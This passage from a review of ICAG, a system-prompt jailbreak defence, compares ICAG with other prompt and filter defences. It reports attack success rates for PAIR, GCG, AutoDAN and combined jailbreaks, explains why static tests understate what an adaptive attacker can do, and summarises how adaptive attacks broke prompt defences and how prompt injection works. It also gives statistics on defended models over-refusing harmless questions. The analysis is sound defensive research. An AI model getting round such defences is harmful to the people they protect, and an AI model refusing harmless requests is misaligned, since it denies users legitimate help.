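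With ICAG-5, GPT-3.5 refused 55% of these harmless questions, up from 32.5%. The XSTest questions are written to look dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Zhou and colleagues describe ICAG's over-refusal as comparable to that of the older defences. On GPT-3.5 this is true of Goal Prioritization, which refuses almost as often and stops far fewer jailbreaks. Self-Reminder and In-Context Defense refuse much less often there, so a deployer would have to weigh ICAG's protection against its additional refusals of harmless requests.

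Further rounds do seem to reduce over-refusal. Between ICAG-0 and ICAG-5, the rate fell on all four models, by 10.5 points on GPT-3.5 and by 3 to 8 points on the others. But the assistant also reflects on wrongly refused XSTest questions during the game, and no ablation separates the effect of this reflection from the effect of the attack agent. Because the training and test questions come from the same set, the improvement might be smaller on other kinds of harmless request.

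The over-refusal rates look odd. Three-quarters of the jailbreak attempts succeeded against Mistral without a defence, yet the model reportedly refused more than a third of harmless questions. One possible cause is the judge's template, which calls every XSTest question "the harmful question".

The earlier version also ranked the defences differently by over-refusal. On GPT-3.5, the rates were 81% for Self-Reminder and 42% for ICAG, the lowest of the four defences. In the final version, ICAG-5 has the highest rate of the four and Self-Reminder has one of the lowest. The final paper doesn't discuss this reversal, so it's hard to put much trust in either ranking.

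Zhou and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. ICAG-5 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model, with GPT-3.5 going from 70.0% to 70.7%. Vicuna scored only 29% with or without the defence, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its result is little evidence of whether the defence reduced ability. MMLU is also a weak test of whether the rules interfere with sensitive but legitimate work, because few of its questions resemble harmful requests.

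### Using one model's prompt on another

Zhou and colleagues also gave each ICAG-5 system prompt to the other three models. They report that the success rate was on average 2.86 points higher than with a model's own prompt. The columns below show which model's game produced the prompt.

| Protected model | GPT-3.5's prompt | Mistral's prompt | Vicuna's prompt | Llama 3's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
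| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.73 | 6.75 | 12.12 | 1.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.89 | 55.96 | 58.94 | 60.62 |
| Vicuna 7B | 52.14 | 55.16 | 51.81 | 52.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

On the first three models, every borrowed prompt does at least as well as the best older defence when averaged over ten attacks, but one attack still gets through often. When GPT-3.5 uses Vicuna's prompt, Combination 2 succeeds on 83.46% of AdvBench instructions, compared with 1.73% under GPT-3.5's own prompt and 90% with no defence. Vicuna has the same rate for this attack under its own prompt, so the figure may be a copying error. However, other results also suggest that borrowed prompts protect GPT-3.5 less well against this attack. It succeeds 52% of the time with Mistral's prompt, and on the Self-Reminder data it succeeds 23% of the time with Vicuna's prompt, compared with 4% with GPT-3.5's own. A deployer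 who borrowed either prompt would lose much of the protection that accounts for ICAG's headline result.

Including Llama 3 as a protected model makes transfer look safer than it is. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 1.54% of attempts without any defence, so even a useless prompt would have seemed to transfer well. Excluding it as a target raises the average increase to about 3.8 points. Mia and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by what it adds to the model's own safety training. On Llama 3, ICAG-5 could add at most 1.54 points of protection in the main tests, and it raised over-refusal from 30.5% to 48%.

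Llama 3 is more informative as the source of a system prompt. Its game probably had few successful attacks to learn from, since none of the 375 attempts with the posted test prompts worked on the undefended model. Yet the system prompt it produced allows an average attack success rate of only 1.23% on GPT-3.5. On Vicuna, the success rate is within a quarter of a percentage point of the rate with Vicuna's own prompt, and Llama 3's prompt is less than half as long.

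## Whether the defence would survive an adaptive attacker

ICAG's near-zero attack success rates on GPT-3.5 come from tests on a fixed list of attacks. Someone attacking a deployed model can try others and keep changing them based on what the model refuses.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses attacks that the evaluators fixed in advance or built without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the jailbreak prompt against it. The notation from ICAG's game shows how the two relate. Let T be a set of test prompts chosen without regard to the system prompt s, and P the set of all possible jailbreak prompts. Then

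$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p \in T}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[J(q, M_s(q+p))\big] \;\le\; \max_{p \in P}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[J(q, M_s(q+p))\big]$$

The left side is the static result, an average over the test prompts. The right side is the success rate of the best jailbreak prompt against this system prompt. Since T is part of P, the average can't exceed the maximum. The static result is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, so a high rate shows that the defence is weak. It sets no upper bound, and a low rate may only mean that the testers chose attacks the defence happens to stop.

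Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that evaluators should judge a defence by the strongest attacker who knows its design and has ample computing power. Computer security has long worked on this assumption. Research on image classifiers supports it, since simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. In their view, tests of language models are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago, because most reuse old jailbreak prompts or run a generic search program with little computing power.

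Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore how much time and computing an attack takes. A deployer might still value a defence that makes an attack take a day instead of a minute, because many attackers would give up. But they point out that a defence that can be broken with a day of rented computing doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

### How Zhou and colleagues produced their attacks

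Several of ICAG's test attacks can't have been adaptive. The posted jailbreak prompts and Combination 2 are ready-made text. GCG needs gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-3.5, so the strings used on GPT-3.5 must have come from a search against another model.

AutoDAN and PAIR are harder to classify. Both improve their prompts through repeated trials on a target, so running them with ICAG's system prompt in place would make them at least partly adaptive. The EMNLP paper states only that each attack follows the setup of its original paper. PAIR succeeded 50% of the time on undefended Mistral and 4% under ICAG-5. If PAIR searched against the defended model, this drop is evidence that ICAG resists an attacker who keeps trying. If Zhou and colleagues replayed prompts that PAIR had found on the undefended model, it shows only that those prompts stopped working.

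The closest test to an adaptive attack used ICAG's own attack agent. After the game, the agent rewrote the posted test prompts, using prompts that had succeeded against the protected model in the last round and the rules that had helped them succeed. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded before and after rewriting.

| Protected model | No defence, as posted | No defence, rewritten | ICAG-5, as posted | ICAG-5, rewritten |
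|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.3 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 91.7 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.2 | 87.7 | 45.9 | 79.7 |

On Vicuna, rewriting the jailbreak prompts raised their success rate under ICAG-5 by 34 points, far more than the defence had lowered it. The rate rose almost as much without a defence, so the agent seems to have made the prompts stronger in general rather than found a way around the rules. On GPT-3.5, rewriting made the prompts less effective even against the undefended model, so the zero success rate under ICAG-5 is weak evidence that the defence would survive a stronger attacker.

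ICAG already fails on Mistral and Vicuna without an adaptive attacker. When Combination 2 is added to the posted prompts, the attack succeeds 91% of the time on Mistral and 87% on Vicuna under ICAG-5, about the same as with no defence. It is unclear whether ICAG would survive an adaptive attacker on GPT-3.5, where no attack in the main test succeeded more than 4% of the time under ICAG-5.

Zhou and colleagues list their assumption of a "relatively static adversary model" as a limitation, and say the method may be less applicable where attackers continuously adapt in more sophisticated ways. They also say its success depends on the quality and diversity of the starting prompts. The first limitation weakens their criticism of older safety instructions as static, because although ICAG's rules change during the game, the deployer also ends up with a fixed text.

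As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication or an adaptive test of ICAG. An adaptive test should be fairly easy to run, because the paper prints a finished system prompt for each model. For now, the evidence has to come from similar defences.

### What happened to other prompt defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants, choosing the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They bypassed all 12, most with success rates above 90%, and checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting scoring errors.

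ICAG was not among the 12. The closest match is RPO, which protects against jailbreaks by adding a piece of text to each request. RPO's developers collected existing attacks, generated more with automated methods, and used gradients to find text that made the model resist them. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96%.

RPO and ICAG both generate attacks and tune a text against them without changing the model's weights. The text then stays fixed while the attacker experiments. However, ICAG's text consists of readable rules, and a rule about out-of-context instructions could cover attacks that never appeared in the game. There is less reason to expect RPO's gradient-tuned string to generalise in this way.

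However, two of the other defences also used readable text and still failed against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and instructs the model to pay extra attention to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Both are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email. In static tests, attack success rates were as low as 1%. An adaptive search raised them above 95% for both defences, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

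Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, but these results show that a defence written into the prompt can score almost perfectly against static attacks and still fail against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and without them. Attack success rates against ICAG on GPT-3.5 would probably rise under a similar attack, but the size of the increase can't be estimated well without a direct test.

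### Stronger attacks that still ignore the defence

Prompt defences can also do badly against attacks not adapted to them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, including Self-Reminder and In-Context Defense but not ICAG. Luo and Han chose five representative attacks based on how well they worked on undefended models, then ran them against each selected defence on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They acknowledge that this selection may miss attacks aimed at particular defences.

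The table shows some of their results. A cut of 18% means that, on average across attacks, a defence removed 18% of the successes an attack had without it, so a success rate of 100% would fall to 82%. Luo and Han measured answer quality on ordinary requests with three other models.

| Defence | Where it acts | Cut in jailbreak success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | Prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
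| In-Context Defense | Prompt | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| RPO | Prompt | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | Prompt | 2.1% | −7.1% |
| Perplexity filter | Input | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| PromptGuard | Input | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| OSS (20 billion parameters) | Input | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard | Input | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Strongest layered combination | Input, prompt and output | 97.4% | −9.2% |

Every input filter did better than every prompt defence, although the perplexity filter was only slightly ahead of Self-Reminder. PromptGuard, with only 86 million parameters, stopped about three times as many attacks as Self-Reminder and did less harm to ordinary answers. The strongest combination put two input filters before Self-Reminder and three output filters after it. It added about two seconds to each response.

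Self-Reminder and In-Context Defense were tested both in the ICAG paper and in Luo and Han's newer tests, so the results can be compared. Zhou and colleagues found that each defence cut the average attack success rate by about 29% across GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, while Luo and Han found cuts of 18% and 12%. The two papers average their results differently, but the gap suggests that ICAG would also do worse in the newer tests. By the same calculation, ICAG-5 cut the success rate in Zhou and colleagues' tests by 98% on GPT-3.5 and 20% on Vicuna, so even a moderate loss of effectiveness would leave little protection on Vicuna.

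If RPO barely helps against ordinary attacks, as its cut of 2% suggests, it may simply be a weak defence. Its failure under adaptive attack would then be weaker evidence about ICAG, which has a much better static result on GPT-3.5. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are more worrying comparisons, because they also did well in static tests.

When Zhou and colleagues tested ICAG, attacks on undefended Llama 3 succeeded only 1.5% of the time on average. In Luo and Han's experiments, three attacks on undefended Llama 3 succeeded on all 100 harmful requests, and MultiJail succeeded on 88%, compared with 6% in the ICAG tests.

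Part of the gap comes from scoring. Luo and Han used a different judge, the HarmBench classifier, and counted a request as jailbroken if any of several attempts worked. The limit was 36 attempts for MultiJail and between 5 and 80 for other attacks. With 36 attempts, undisguised harmful requests succeeded 26% of the time on Llama 3, so repetition alone doesn't explain the rates of 88% and 100%. Llama 3 looked almost immune in ICAG's tests largely because the attacks were weak and were tried only a few times. Nobody has measured whether ICAG's rules would help against the stronger attacks.

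The result for the layered combination has the same limitation as any static test, because Luo and Han did not design new attacks to get past the whole combination. They repeated the measurement on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and found cuts of 100% and 96%, while the models refused about 8% of XSTest's harmless questions. Nasr and colleagues tested their 12 defences one at a time, so their results don't show how well layers would hold up together.

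### Could the game simply be run again?

ICAG's system prompt doesn't have to stay fixed. Running the game takes little compute, so a deployer could collect new jailbreak prompts, rerun the game and replace the rules in the prompt. Two later defences offer some evidence on how well this might work.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, ran a contest much like ICAG's. Their defender also wrote rules in response to successful jailbreaks and changed no weights, but the rules went to a separate guard model that screened each request. The guard was GPT-4o-mini, and it protected Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which they chose for its relatively weak safety training. In each round, an attack system had up to 30 tries at each harmful request, revising its approach between tries. The defender then updated the rules and checked them against harmless requests.

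The updates helped the guard, which blocked none of the attacks at first and 45% by the fourth and last round. Successful attacks took 11 tries on average by then, up from 1.5, and later guards also blocked more of the attacks from earlier rounds. But the attacker still succeeded on 55% of requests in the last round, and might have succeeded on more if allowed more than 30 tries.

The attacks in each round faced the guard's most recent rules, so the attacker moved last for the 45% figure. Huang and colleagues also tested the final guard on fixed prompts from outside benchmarks, and it blocked 99% of those from JailBreakBench and 100% of those from AdvBench. This test included no attacks devised after the guard's final update. The initial guard had already blocked 96% of the JailBreakBench prompts despite stopping none of the attacks in the contest, so a static benchmark would have made even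 that guard look like a good defence.

The estimated cost of model use by the attacker and defender also rose each round, from $1.00 in the first to $4.31 in the fourth. That is still cheap, but the deployer has to pay for a strong attacker as well as a defender. ICAG's attack agent was too weak on GPT-3.5 to serve as that attacker, so rerunning the same game may not be enough without a better one.

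The defence can also change during an attack. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) put a small language model in front of the protected one to rewrite every request. When the protected model refuses, the system treats the request as harmful and adjusts the small model's weights to make refusal more likely for similar requests. The system updates the small model after every five inputs and leaves the protected model unchanged.

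Kaneko and colleagues ran five attacks, including AutoDAN and PAIR, directly against the defended models, so the attacks could respond to the defence. Against a larger version of Llama 3 than the one Zhou and colleagues used, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time with no defence. The rewriting model reduced this to 61% when its weights stayed fixed and to 31% when it kept learning. Defensive Prompt Patch, which is closer to ICAG because it is a fixed text tuned in advance, reduced it only to 81%.

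This is good evidence that updating during an attack helps. Updating also didn't seem to damage answers to harmless requests, since the protected model's outputs matched the reference answers slightly better than with no defence. But across all five attacks and three protected models, between 23% and 38% of attempts succeeded. The attacker and the defence kept changing together, so neither clearly adapted last. The attacks were general-purpose, though, and none was designed to exploit how the defence learns. Kaneko and colleagues say the defence's effectiveness against entirely new techniques remains uncertain.

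One round of ICAG takes one to two hours, whereas PAIR made at most 20 attempts per request in these experiments. An attacker could finish before the defender had completed a single round, and so would face the same system prompt throughout.
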